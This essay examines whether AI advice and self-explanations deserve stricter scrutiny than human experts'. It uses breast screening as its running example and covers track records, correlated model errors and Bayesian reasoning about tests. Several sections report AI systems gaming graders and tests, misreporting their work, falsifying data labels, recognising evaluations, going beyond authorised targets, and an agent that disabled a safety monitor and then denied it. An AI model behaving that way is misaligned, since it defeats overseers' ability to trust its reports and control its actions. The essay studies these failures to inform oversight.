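If an error is irreversible, the check has to come before the action. Engineers can often check a bridge design before anyone drives over the bridge, because the theory of loads and materials is fairly complete and a colleague can redo the calculations. A surgeon deciding whether to remove an organ has no such calculation, so hospitals use second opinions, and they can do the same with an AI's advice. Where even experts have little to go on, evidence about how the adviser reached its answer may be the best available before the operation. Any account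 of that process would need to be verified, because a plausible but false one could encourage people to take a step they can't undo.

A check can also confirm an answer to the wrong question. The checkers of the Riemann hypothesis were lucky that Mathlib already defined exactly what they wanted to know. Most people who consult an expert have no definition that precise. Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, argues that people who lack crucial understanding can't work out what they need to know, so they can't just order answers from mathematicians and ignore the reasons. Fok and Weld make a similar point with a maze that has three exits. A valid path to one exit proves that it can be reached, but not that it is the nearest. Checking that requires the shortest path to each of the three.

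This problem gets worse if a system learns to satisfy the check. Thezvi writes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing work that AI graders rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. This is one blogger's impression, but the same post reports mostly negative feedback from users, even though the model's best benchmark scores are close to those of its leading rivals. Some models also behave differently when they detect a test, which weakens any check they can recognise.

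Finally, a correct answer can come with a harmful side effect that the check doesn't cover. For example, a file containing a correct proof could also damage the computer that opens it. Mint reports that the people who verified the Riemann proof ran their checks on an inert export of it, to isolate them from any malicious code in the original files.

An AI agent told to shorten a hospital's waiting list for biopsies might do so by moving women with vague symptoms to another list. The waiting time, which is what the hospital checks, would fall. A faithful account from the agent would reveal the problem, but so would a log of its actions, which the hospital's computers can record without relying on the agent's honesty. A human manager could shorten the list the same way, and the same kind of log would reveal it.

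### What the screening service can check

The biopsy recommendation contains several claims, which different people can check at different times.

| Claim | Who can check it | When |
|---|---|---|
| The image shows a mass with an irregular edge | Another radiologist | The same day |
| Such masses are often cancerous | Researchers, using past biopsies | Before the patient arrives |
| This mass is cancerous | A laboratory | Soon after the biopsy |
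| This cancer would have harmed her without treatment | Usually nobody | Never, if she has treatment |
| A woman whom the service sent home had no cancer | The service, if it follows her health | Months or years later |
| The irregular edge led to the recommendation | Someone who can change the input and repeat the reading | At any time for the model, but rarely for the radiologist |

The single-standard view works well for the woman who has the biopsy. The laboratory will soon report whether the mass is cancer, so she loses little if the recommendation really came from a line in her referral letter.

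Biopsy results cannot reveal the cancers a model misses, because no laboratory examines tissue from the women who go home. Suppose that 100 women have cancers with irregular edges, and that the referral letters of 90 of them mention a suspicion of cancer. A model that depends on the letters recommends biopsies for those 90, and the laboratory confirms all 90 cancers. The other ten women go home. For months, every biopsy result the doctor receives makes the model look excellent. She learns about the ten missed cancers only when they grow large enough for someone to notice.

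She could find the fault sooner without asking the model anything. If radiologists reread a random sample of the images the model cleared, they might find some of the missed masses within weeks. She could also rerun the model without the letters. Both methods have equivalents for checking a radiologist's decisions.

But a random sample may contain none of the ten women, and the doctor will delete the letters only if she suspects them. Each file contains many other things that could have influenced the model, and she can't test them all. If the model's account had mentioned the referral letter, she would have known what to delete first.

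## Novelty, missing track records and scale

A radiologist could also rely too heavily on referral letters. The doctor who runs the screening service may worry more about the model, because hospitals have employed radiologists for about a century and have seen most of the ways they go wrong. The model is new, its developer may replace it next spring, and a thousand other hospitals may be using the same version. Supporters of a stricter standard for AI can argue from these differences without claiming that AI explains itself worse than people do.

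### Hill's argument

Hill grants that AI may be as transparent as people, but focuses on the part of each decision that stays hidden. Hill argues that in people this hidden part is stable, similar from person to person, and safe, because it evolved slowly and in similar environments. In AI it changes quickly, differs between systems trained on different data for different goals, and may not be safe. If the amount of transparency we should demand depends on what the hidden part is like, a person and an AI that explain themselves equally well may not deserve equal trust.

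The most extreme example comes from writers who think AI could destroy humanity. An AI might decide to turn the universe into paper clips as a strange way of following its instructions, which a person wouldn't do, however obscure their reasoning may be. Hill's more ordinary example is discrimination. People will go on being racist in predictable ways, but an AI that learned from them could find new ways to be racist and to hide it.

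People are only roughly uniform. According to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, Barbara Mellers and colleagues found in 2015 that the best forecasters predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters predicted events 60 days ahead. The GPs in Plymouth also weighed the same facts about a patient differently. Hill can rely instead on the weaker claim that people differ within a range that other people have already seen.

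"Safe" also needs qualifying. For many years, surgeons removed more breast tissue than necessary, and Hill seems too confident about humanity's survival given how many nuclear weapons a few people control. Patients are protected from a bad doctor mostly by her limited caseload and by colleagues who know what to look for.

Hill's claim about stability is the strongest of the three. Radiologists change as they tire and age, but in familiar ways, while OpenAI reported that monitors were substantially worse at following one model's reasoning than its predecessor's. The claim that AI systems are diverse is the weakest, because models from different companies make many of the same mistakes. This similarity doesn't make them safe, since they can still be unlike people.

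Hill denies that this is a double standard. If new kinds of people appeared who varied and changed as fast as AI does, and who might care as little about human concerns, nobody should entrust decisions to them either. Hill accepts that the difference might disappear if there were only one kind of AI, which changed slowly and had been observed for a long time. The argument therefore shows that overseers need more evidence about AI than about people because of what people don't yet know about it, but that evidence could be a *track record* (a history of checked answers from the same source on similar cases) rather than a process account.

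### When a track record carries over

A newly qualified radiologist has no track record of her own, so her hospital relies on that of other radiologists. She has the same kind of eyes and brain as they do, went through similar training, passed the same exams and holds a licence she could lose. The exams cover a tiny part of her future work, but they are informative because people who misunderstand a subject tend to do so in ways examiners know how to detect.

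*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that exams designed for people are valid tests of a model only if the model misunderstands things in the same ways people do. A model that misunderstands differently can answer the exam questions correctly without understanding the concept they test. The paper found many such cases, even in models that looked highly capable at the time.

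People also infer too much from a model's record. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected 19,000 examples of people seeing a model succeed or fail at one question and then predicting its success at others. The predictions followed consistent patterns, but the models' abilities did not match them. When the stakes were high, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than less capable ones on the questions people chose to give them, because good answers elsewhere had made people too confident.

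A model's track record can also fail to carry over to its next version. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, explains that developers update medical models partly because conditions change, such as when a hospital switches to new record-keeping software, richer people move into the area, or a celebrity's diagnosis leads many more people to get tested for a rare disease. But an update can make a model worse, and even presenting the same training data in a different order can produce a substantially different model. Doctors who have learned when to trust the old version may then trust the new one at the wrong times. Hatherley cites work by Bansal and colleagues in which the joint performance of people and AI fell sharply after updates and recovered only once people had learned how the new version behaved.

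Telling doctors about every update wouldn't solve this. Ferrario and Hatherley (2026) argue in *Update Opacity* that it would overwhelm them with detail, and propose thresholds so that users are told only about changes large enough to affect how much they should rely on the system.

The hospital can address some of these worries by running the new version on all of last year's mammograms overnight and comparing the results with the biopsies and the old version's answers. It could not test a new radiologist nearly as extensively before her first day. This test replaces much of the lost record, but only for the kinds of cases in the archive.

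A verified account could help with the other cases by showing where the model's track record applies. If the doctor knew that the model relied on referral letters, she would know that its excellent results were little evidence of how it would perform at a clinic where women refer themselves.

### How much a clean record shows

Suppose a model has handled n cases without a failure. If its true failure rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of such a clean run is

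(1 − p)ⁿ

For small p this is close to e^(−pn). Since e⁻³ is about 0.05, the chance falls to 5% when pn is about 3, which gives an upper limit on the failure rate of

p ≈ 3/n

If the true rate were higher than this, the chance of seeing at least one failure would have been above 95%. Drug safety researchers call this the rule of three, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* dates its first discussion in the medical literature to 1975.

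A model that handles 10,000 test cases without a failure could still have a failure rate as high as 0.03%. At 10 million uses a day, that would mean 3,000 failures a day. A radiologist who reads 10,000 mammograms a year and has the same record could be making three mistakes a year. These are upper limits, and the true number could be zero for both. To bring the model's limit down to three failures a day, testers would need 10 million cases without a failure.

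The rule also applies to groups within the record. If only 300 of the 10,000 cases were women under 40, the failure rate for those women could be as high as 1%. A record without failures is also reassuring only if someone would have noticed a failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers who see a report of no harmful events to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. For example, a screening service that counts only its biopsy results hasn't looked for the cancers it missed.

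Developers can sometimes learn more from a small test than the rule of three allows. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that developers typically test a model on hundreds or thousands of queries before it processes billions a day. They measured how likely the model was to fail on each query, even if the probability was only one in 10,000, instead of just recording whether it failed. The highest of these probabilities rose predictably with the number of queries, so the researchers could extrapolate to larger numbers. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk of a model giving out dangerous chemical or biological information across 90,000 queries, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk.

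But the testers have to specify the failure in advance, and their queries have to resemble the ones the model will receive in use. The method wouldn't find a dependence on referral letters if nobody had thought to test for it.

Volume alone doesn't justify a stricter standard for AI. If doctors with the same failure rate saw those 10 million patients, there would be just as many failures and each patient would face the same risk, but the failures would cluster differently.

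### One mistake in a thousand hospitals

If 1,000 hospital doctors each have an independent 1% chance of a particular blind spot, such as missing a certain kind of tumour in dense breast tissue, about ten of them will have it, and the number will nearly always be between 4 and 17. If one model with the same 1% chance fills all 1,000 posts, there is a 99% chance that no post is affected and a 1% chance that all of them are. The expected number of affected posts is ten either way, but the worst realistic outcome is far worse with the model.

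The blind spot would also be harder to notice. The ten doctors who miss these tumours can be compared with the 990 who find them, and a woman who seeks a second opinion will probably get a better one. If every hospital uses the same faulty model, they all miss the same tumours, so no hospital's results look unusual.

On the other hand, one inspection of the model covers every copy. If a thorough inspection costs £100,000, that is £100 per post, while inspecting all the doctors equally thoroughly would cost £100 million. This is probably the best argument from scale for asking more of AI, because it doesn't assume that the model is worse than a doctor. It leaves open what the inspection should involve, which could be, for example, a verified process account or a much larger outcome check.

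The contrast is less sharp in practice. Doctors' errors aren't independent, because doctors can learn the same mistaken theory, as the surgeons did with breast cancer. Copies of a model also aren't necessarily identical. Hatherley describes hospitals that each update their copy on local data, so the same patient could receive different diagnoses at two hospitals. One inspection would then cover only one hospital's copy.

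### Whether a different model would notice

Hospitals could try to restore some independence by using models from different companies. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested how much this would help. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

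Later work found the same problem in newer models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models judge which of two responses was better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91–93% of the time, but they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have been. The researchers express the loss as an effective number of judges:

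effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. For these three models ρ was 0.56, so they provided about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. Adding five weaker models to a group of six leading ones doubled the effective number of judges, from 1.9 to 3.8, because the weaker models made different mistakes.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems. Every model was wrong on the same 17 problems (5.2%), more than twice the rate predicted from the correlations between pairs of models. Voting among the models could not have produced a correct answer to those 17, because none of them gave one.

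Even when some model is right, the others can outvote it. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), for 98.4% of questions, at least one of 15 models answered correctly, but their majority vote was right on 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found that voting among programs written by twelve models brought less than half the improvement that would have been possible if the programs had failed independently.

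These studies didn't give the same questions to people, who also tend to make the same mistakes as each other on misleading questions. But Kim and colleagues cite a comparison by Wenger and Kenett, who found that models' responses to creative tasks resembled each other much more than people's did. For the screening service, a second model is probably a weaker check than it appears. A radiologist who rereads some of the images may add more, even if she is less accurate than either model, as long as her mistakes differ from theirs.

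Shared judgement can do harm even when it is more accurate. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) model two firms that each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use a shared algorithm that ranks them more accurately. If both use the algorithm, the firm that chooses second usually gets the algorithm's second choice. If that firm used its own ranking instead, it would sometimes find a better candidate whom the algorithm had underrated. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under two general conditions, there is always some algorithm more accurate than the firms that both would choose to use, even though they would hire better people overall if neither used it.

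A nearly perfect algorithm would pick the two best candidates, so the theorem doesn't show that shared algorithms are harmful in general. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates a limit on the loss in a hiring market of this kind and concludes that the risk to overall welfare doesn't seem serious. The theorem also depends on competition for the same candidates, and women don't compete for biopsies.

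Individuals can still lose out. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each used a randomly chosen language model to select the top quarter of applicants for interview. About 20% of applicants got no interview at any firm, compared with an expected 0.3% if the firms had chosen at random. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, but the rest had no other firm to apply to.

### Forecasting and the end of novelty

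Scale also helps AI build a track record. At 10 million uses a day, a model handles 10,000 cases in under a minute and a half, while the radiologist takes a year. The volume helps only if someone finds out which answers were right, so forecasting is a good test of how quickly a record can replace the missing experience. People and AI systems can answer the same questions, and events later show who was right. Metaculus (2026), a forecasting platform, notes that nobody knows the answers in advance, so a model can't have memorised them.

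Metaculus compares a team of its professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI forecasting systems, or bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bots' scores, where zero would be a tie and a negative score means the professionals did better:

| Season | Bots' score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
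| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The professionals' lead in summer 2026 was so small that chance could easily explain it, although four of them ranked above every individual bot. In February, Metaculus had projected that AI could overtake the professionals by mid-2027. In September, AI systems finished first, second and fifth in the Metaculus Cup, a contest with hundreds of entrants. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* also found that AI had probably matched the best human forecasters on that benchmark. Robert de Neufville, who works with a company that builds AI forecasters, wrote in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that he had changed his mind within a year about whether AI forecasters were close to human performance.

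For questions about the next few months, the novelty argument has lost most of its force. Someone deciding how much to trust a leading forecasting bot can look at its record, and a faithful account of how it reached a forecast of 70% would add little. The bots do explain their forecasts, and the Hindustan Times considers this useful for persuading decision-makers, but a plausible explanation could persuade them even if it were unfaithful.

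The record is limited. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 in the summer, so the good results apply only to the best bots. The Metaculus Cup tests forecasts about four months ahead, and competent AI forecasters haven't existed long enough for anyone to test them rigorously over several years. Developers can test a bot sooner by giving it old data and asking it about past events, which doesn't work with human forecasters because they would remember what happened. But developers have to make sure that the model didn't learn the answers in training.

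The scores also show how quickly a track record goes out of date. Anyone who judged the 2026 bots by the mid-2025 results would have badly underrated them. The bots had improved, but a bad update could make an old record too favorable.

The novelty argument stops applying as checked answers accumulate, but this happens separately for each kind of case and each version of a system. Likewise, a surgeon with an excellent record who takes up a new operation has almost no record for that operation, and her hospital should watch her more closely for a while. Even a long record is a reliable guide only if the model behaves in use as it did when people were checking it.

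In breast screening, the argument may hold for much longer than in forecasting. If a missed cancer takes two years to appear and the developer replaces the model every year, no version will have a complete record before it is replaced. The hospital could insist on keeping one version for longer, but its patients would then miss any improvements in the newer ones.

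## What changes if the AI may have reasons to mislead

Suppose a radiologist reads mammograms carefully in the weeks when auditors visit and hurries through them the rest of the year. Her audited results would be excellent, but the hospital would learn little from them about her work in other weeks. Supporters of the stricter standard worry that an AI system could also work more carefully when audited, and that its accounts of its own work could help hide the difference.

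### Three sources of a false account

Some false accounts are confabulations, like the reasons people gave for choosing a photograph they had rejected. A model that says it carried the 1, when it added the numbers another way, gains nothing from the mistake. Confabulation should produce errors even when nobody benefits, and some of those errors should make the speaker look worse. Most of the misleading explanations that Mayne and colleagues found fit this pattern, since the models misdescribed how they had used ordinary facts such as a person's education.

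Training can also produce false accounts, even without any intention to deceive. Developers have a model attempt many tasks, a person or another model grades the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. If the grader can't tell whether the model tested its code, a false claim to have tested it scores as well as a true one. The resulting errors are likely to make the work look better than it was, mostly where the grader can't check.

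There is good evidence that models pursue high scores. METR gave GPT-5.6 Sol more than 100 coding tasks, and the model broke rules or exploited loopholes more than any other public model METR had tested. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR estimated that Sol could complete tasks that take a person about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, or more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR trusted neither figure. OpenAI said the model cheated because it was too eager to finish tasks and read instructions too permissively.

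The same overeagerness could affect what a model reports afterwards. In one test, OpenAI gives a model a task that needs a web search but makes the search tool unavailable, then checks whether the model admits it couldn't search. At the highest reasoning setting, Sol failed to admit this ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. Sol also made misleading statements about its coding work four times as often. These tests don't show that a particular reward caused any of the false statements, but the errors make the work look better.

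The most worrying source of false accounts would be a model with aims of its own. Training might leave a model consistently pursuing an aim its developers didn't choose, and giving false accounts because accurate ones would lead people to stop it. We would then expect its false accounts to protect that aim across unrelated tasks, even when honesty would have earned a better score. There is little evidence of such behaviour. OpenAI reserves the top grade on its severity scale for misbehaviour that forms part of a broader plan, and neither Sol nor Astra received that grade in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. The UK's AI Security Institute found no cases of Astra sabotaging AI safety research of its own accord.

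One result from Apollo Research is harder to classify. In a simulated research project on the welfare of AI models, Sol falsified data labels in 36 of 100 runs and Astra in 17 of 10,000. When the instructions explained what harm inaccurate data would do, Astra falsified labels in none of 20,000 runs, compared with about 34 expected at the earlier rate. Random error wouldn't explain that difference, but it doesn't show that Astra had a hidden aim, because a careless model might also take more care once given a reason to.

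A case from October 2026 shows how hard it is to tell these sources apart. An agent (a model that carries out tasks using software tools) using GPT-6 Astra was doing routine coding work inside OpenAI. It removed a safety monitor from a program and denied doing so when the user asked, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026). Three days earlier, an agent using another OpenAI model had suppressed safety alerts. Both agents had considered whether to keep the safeguards, then treated ordinary instructions as permission to weaken them.

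The denial could be a confabulation, if the agent had lost track of its changes during the task. Training could have produced it, if reports of trouble-free work tended to score well. Or the agent could have had a tendency to avoid monitoring. OpenAI has suggested that the behaviour might be "benign" over-persistence, according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), but admits that it has no satisfying explanation. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system* reports that the company is testing whether its models tend to avoid monitoring and look for reasons to justify doing so.

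OpenAI plans to run paired tests, restart agents many times from the same point, and examine their activations. Two paired jobs might be identical except that the agent could remove a monitor in one and a different useful component in the other. An agent that removed both equally often would probably be careless, while one that mostly removed monitors would have a problem specific to them.

The monitor's absence from the code showed that the denial was false, whatever the agent's motive. The denial was about what the agent did, which is easier to check than why it did it. The case is therefore a better argument for keeping independent records of what agents do than for asking them to explain themselves.

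### How much a passed test proves

Motives matter more when they can affect the tests themselves. Suppose that 1,000 of 20,000 AI systems (5%) are bad, meaning that they behave well only when someone tests them, and the other 19,000 are sound. If bad systems pass a safety test 95% of the time and sound ones 99% of the time, 950 bad systems and 18,810 sound ones pass. A pass therefore lowers the probability that an overseer's system is bad only from 5% to 4.8%.

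The general rule is Bayes' theorem, which can be written in terms of odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the system is bad / chance if it is sound)

For a pass, the fraction is 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96, so the odds hardly change. Evidence is informative only if bad and sound systems produce it at clearly different rates.

Now suppose the overseer also has an independent probe, perhaps one that examines activations. The probe flags 80% of bad systems and 10% of sound ones, and it is no more likely to miss a bad system that passed the test than any other bad system. Among the systems that passed, it leaves 190 bad ones and 16,929 sound ones unflagged, so the probability that one of these unflagged systems is bad falls to about 1.1%.

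| What the overseer learns (invented numbers) | Probability that the system is bad |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 5% |
| It passed the test | 4.8% |
| It passed, and gave an assurance that both kinds of system would give | 4.8% |
| It passed, and the probe stayed silent | 1.1% |
| It passed, and the probe flagged it | 29% |
| It failed the test | 21% |

An AI's assurance that its motives are sound, however long or well argued, doesn't change the probability that they are bad, because a system with bad motives would give the same assurance. Suppose that probability is 4.8%, and that a tenth of systems with bad motives would admit them when asked but no sound system would. An admission would then show that the system has bad motives, while a denial would lower the probability only to 4.3%. The possibility of bad motives is therefore a reason to demand verified accounts, and merely asking for more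 explanation would achieve little.

Nobody has a reliable figure to replace the 5%. More testing may not solve the problem either, because a bad system that passes one test by recognising it may recognise the others for the same reason. A run of 100 passes would lower the probability to about 0.1% if the results were independent, but the last 99 would add little if the system recognised every test.

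A failed test is more informative than a passed one. In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release its GPT-6.1 Astra model because of poor test results. In CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, says the model fell short on staying within its authorisation and on how it told users about its work. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* adds that the model showed more deception than its predecessor and sometimes failed to disclose accurately what it had or hadn't done.

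Jain also described a trade-off between keeping a model within its scope and stopping it from giving up too easily, and said GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models. That sounds more like a side effect of training than a concealed plan, since a system trying to pass would presumably have hidden these faults. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) confirms the decision and says the company now requires stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training.

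### Models that recognise tests

Real models do notice when people are testing them. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research trained two models, o3 and o4-mini, to follow principles such as taking no covert actions. Covert actions fell about thirtyfold, but the models often realised that researchers were testing their alignment, which made it harder to judge how well the training had worked. Tangermann's *OpenAI Tries to Train AI Not to Deceive Users* quotes a chain of thought in which o3 works out that a high score would stop its developers from deploying it and concludes that its instructions are probably part of a test.

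Newer models seem to recognise more often that they are being tested. In Apollo's tests of GPT-6 Astra, 41% of the samples showed test awareness in the chain of thought, compared with 28% for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning setting. At Astra's highest setting, the figure was 51%. Because of this awareness, and because it had only three days for testing, Apollo did not treat the low rates of misbehaviour it found as substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way. thezvi reports that OpenAI found more signs of test awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. These figures don't include awareness that a model doesn't write down, which researchers need other tools to detect.

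A model can recognise a test without behaving any differently, just as a radiologist may read exam images the same way she reads real ones. Recognition could even make a model behave worse. The AI Security Institute put Astra through simulated security exercises in which it seemed to have internet access by accident. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled out internet use more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. Astra often considered that the setting might be simulated, and sometimes correctly spotted flaws in the simulation. The institute doesn't yet know whether this affected Astra's actions, but Astra may have overstepped more because it believed its actions would have no real consequences.

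A model could also do badly on purpose, for example to hide an ability. Transformer quotes OpenAI admitting that it would probably fail to catch the model Astra doing this covertly.

Supporters of the single-standard view can reply that overseers should check real work instead of setting exams. If radiologists reread a random sample of the mammograms a model read last month, the model could not have known which images they would choose, so its results on the sample should be typical of its work, whatever its motives. The same method would expose a radiologist who hurries when no auditor is present. It gives less protection against an agent that could do irreversible harm in one action, and developers can't use it before a model has done any real work.

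### How far GPT-6 Astra stays within its limits

As a substitute, OpenAI replayed 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff, keeping each conversation up to the last step and having Sol and Astra each produce that step again. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 for Sol. Astra's chain of thought showed awareness of being tested more often than Sol's (9.6% of tasks against 2.8%), but Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags when OpenAI excluded the tasks where either model had shown this awareness. The replays were fairly realistic. When another model had to choose which of two records was the original, it picked Astra's replay 43% of the time, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart.

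The improvement was larger in tests of whether a model stays within its authorised scope. OpenAI designed one such test after models it was evaluating escaped their isolated environment and breached another company, Hugging Face, in July 2026. It gives the model extremely hard security problems, along with an easier target that the model has no permission to attack. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did. The system card gives 55% for Sol at its highest reasoning setting, and again zero for Astra.

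In another test, which OpenAI built after Astra's training had ended, the models ran into barriers such as an access-denied message. Sol tried to get around the barrier in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. In simulated office work with ambiguous instructions, 18.8% of Sol's runs had an unintended outcome, such as an unauthorised purchase, compared with 3.4% of Astra's.

*OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the test with the forbidden target is contrived and easy to recognise. It also points out that the biggest improvements came in situations like the Hugging Face breach, while more realistic settings showed only a two- or threefold gain. This pattern would make sense if OpenAI had trained away the most embarrassing behaviour without fixing its cause.

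The critic understates the office results, where the gain was more than fivefold. The gain was closer to threefold only when the models also had written rules about when to ask for permission. A sound model might also improve most where its developers had worked hardest, so the pattern doesn't settle whether this model is sound. OpenAI says it didn't build training exercises to match this test, although its training penalised cheating and unauthorised actions in general.

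Astra probably oversteps less often than Sol in ordinary work. Any other explanation of the replay results would require Astra to have recognised a large share of the replays, written nothing about it, and behaved better because of it. The results are weaker evidence about rare, high-stakes situations, which the replays may not include.

The October denial doesn't contradict the replay results, even though it came from an agent using Astra. OpenAI lists disabling a monitor as an example of serious misbehaviour. The 34 flags in 54,218 tasks amount to about one in 1,600, and at that rate a company that runs agents all day should expect to see such cases.

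### Vetting people in positions of trust

Human experts have reasons to mislead too. A radiologist might own shares in the company that makes the scanner, or earn a fee for every biopsy. A longer account of her reasoning would not help much, because she could write a convincing one whether or not the money had influenced her. A hospital can require her to disclose the interest, so that colleagues know which recommendations to check, or keep her out of the decisions it affects. For an AI, the nearest equivalent to disclosure would be a statement from the developer of what the training rewarded. If the training rewarded the model for every cancer found and never penalised an unnecessary biopsy, the doctor who runs the screening service would know to check for unnecessary biopsies.

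Governments require more than an applicant's word before trusting her with secrets. Investigators examine her finances and records and interview people who know her, because a spy would also claim to be loyal. So people do sometimes demand verification from each other when bad faith is a real possibility and could do great harm.

Some US agencies also use the polygraph, which records signs such as breathing, sweating and blood pressure while a person answers questions. It checks process, because the examiner looks for bodily signs of deception instead of waiting for a secret to leak. *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a review of the evidence by the US National Research Council, concluded that the test was not accurate enough for federal agencies to rely on when screening employees.

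In the review's example, ten of 10,000 employees are spies. A polygraph set to catch eight of the spies would also flag 1,598 innocent people, so only about one in 200 of those flagged would be a spy. If examiners set it to flag only about 40 people, eight of the ten spies would pass. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who sold secrets to the Soviet Union, passed polygraph tests in 1986 and 1991.

At the stricter setting, this polygraph is nearly as accurate as the invented probe for AI systems. Both catch 80% of the guilty, but the polygraph wrongly flags 16% of the innocent, compared with 10% for the probe. An employee flagged by the polygraph is much less likely to be guilty than an AI system flagged by the probe, mainly because only one employee in 1,000 is a spy, while one AI system in 20 was bad in the invented example. An agency can require such a check for decades and still get poor evidence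 from it. Anyone who demands a similar check for AI should first ask how often it is wrong, which researchers can measure only on systems whose faults they already know.

However, false alarms about AI do less harm than false alarms about people. An agency that acted on every polygraph result would damage 1,598 innocent people's careers to catch eight spies. A hospital that wrongly suspects a model can delay using it for a week to run more tests, although patients may wait longer for a useful tool. An imperfect check is therefore easier to justify for an AI than for a person, even if both are equally likely to mislead.

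## Checking an AI's account against its internal workings

One argument for holding AI to a stricter standard is that overseers can check an AI's account of its process against what happened inside it, so they can reasonably insist on a faithful one. Engineers can record every number a language model computes on the way to an answer. They can also change some of those numbers, or delete a line of the input, and run the model again. Nobody can record a radiologist's thoughts, so overseers can't check a radiologist's account this way. Demanding faithfulness without being able to enforce it would mostly encourage radiologists to make their accounts more convincing.

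An early version of the argument relied on testing an algorithm from the outside. In *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018), Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Cass Sunstein discuss how a court could find out whether an employer discriminated. A manager who rejected a woman may not know why he did it, or may lie about it. If an algorithm ranked the applicants, an investigator can resubmit an application with one fact changed and see whether the ranking moves. Nobody has to understand the algorithm's formula, but the employer has to keep the algorithm and its training data.

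Like hint tests, this method changes only the input, so the investigator has to guess which fact to change. Examining the model's internals might reveal an influence nobody had thought to test.

### From "can" to "should"

An account isn't worth demanding just because engineers can check it. A hospital could track its radiologists' eye movements all day, but it would probably learn too little to justify the trouble. Günther and Kasirzadeh's view that decisions should be as transparent as reasonably possible therefore also needs the premise that the extra check finds faults that easier checks miss.

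People would also have a reason to refuse brain scans however good the scanners became. A scanner that could show whether a radiologist's recommendation came from the edge of the mass or from the letter would probably also show that she dislikes a colleague and is thinking of leaving her husband. The hospital has a legitimate interest in the recommendation but none in her marriage, and she might think less freely if she knew she was being watched. Most people wouldn't extend this right to privacy to an AI model, though good evidence that models have experiences could change that. If the radiologist is exempt because of her right to privacy, the model's stricter treatment doesn't imply that its accounts are worse than hers.

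Inspecting a model can invade someone's privacy, because its activations contain information about the people it deals with. Anthropic's tool for translating activations into text can reveal a user's sex or occupation when the conversation hints at it. A hospital that stores its model's activations would have to protect them as carefully as the patient files the model read.

Even if engineers can read a model's internals, the model's own account is useful because it is short. A full record of the internals behind one biopsy recommendation might be too long for anyone to read, while "I relied on the edge and ignored the letter" gives the engineers two specific claims to test. But if reading internals ever becomes easy, overseers might stop asking models to explain themselves, and a stricter standard for AI would then be a rule about inspection rather than explanation.

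Most hospitals could not do these checks themselves. A hospital that uses a model over the internet receives the model's text but not its activations. Only the developer can examine those, unless it publishes the model for anyone to run.

### Catching a false account

Claude 3.5 Haiku's claim that it added 36 and 59 by carrying the 1 is the simplest case of an account that fails a check against the model's internal workings. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Anthropic researchers, presents the evidence. The researchers trained a more readable network to stand in for parts of the model. Its units, called features, each tend to respond to something a person can recognise, such as a number ending in 9. The researchers traced how the features influenced one another and drew these links in an *attribution graph*. They also suppressed features to check whether the model's output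 changed as the graph predicted.

The model learned to explain arithmetic from people's written explanations, but it learned to do arithmetic through training that adjusted its parameters until the answers came out right, and nothing in that process made its explanations match the method it uses.

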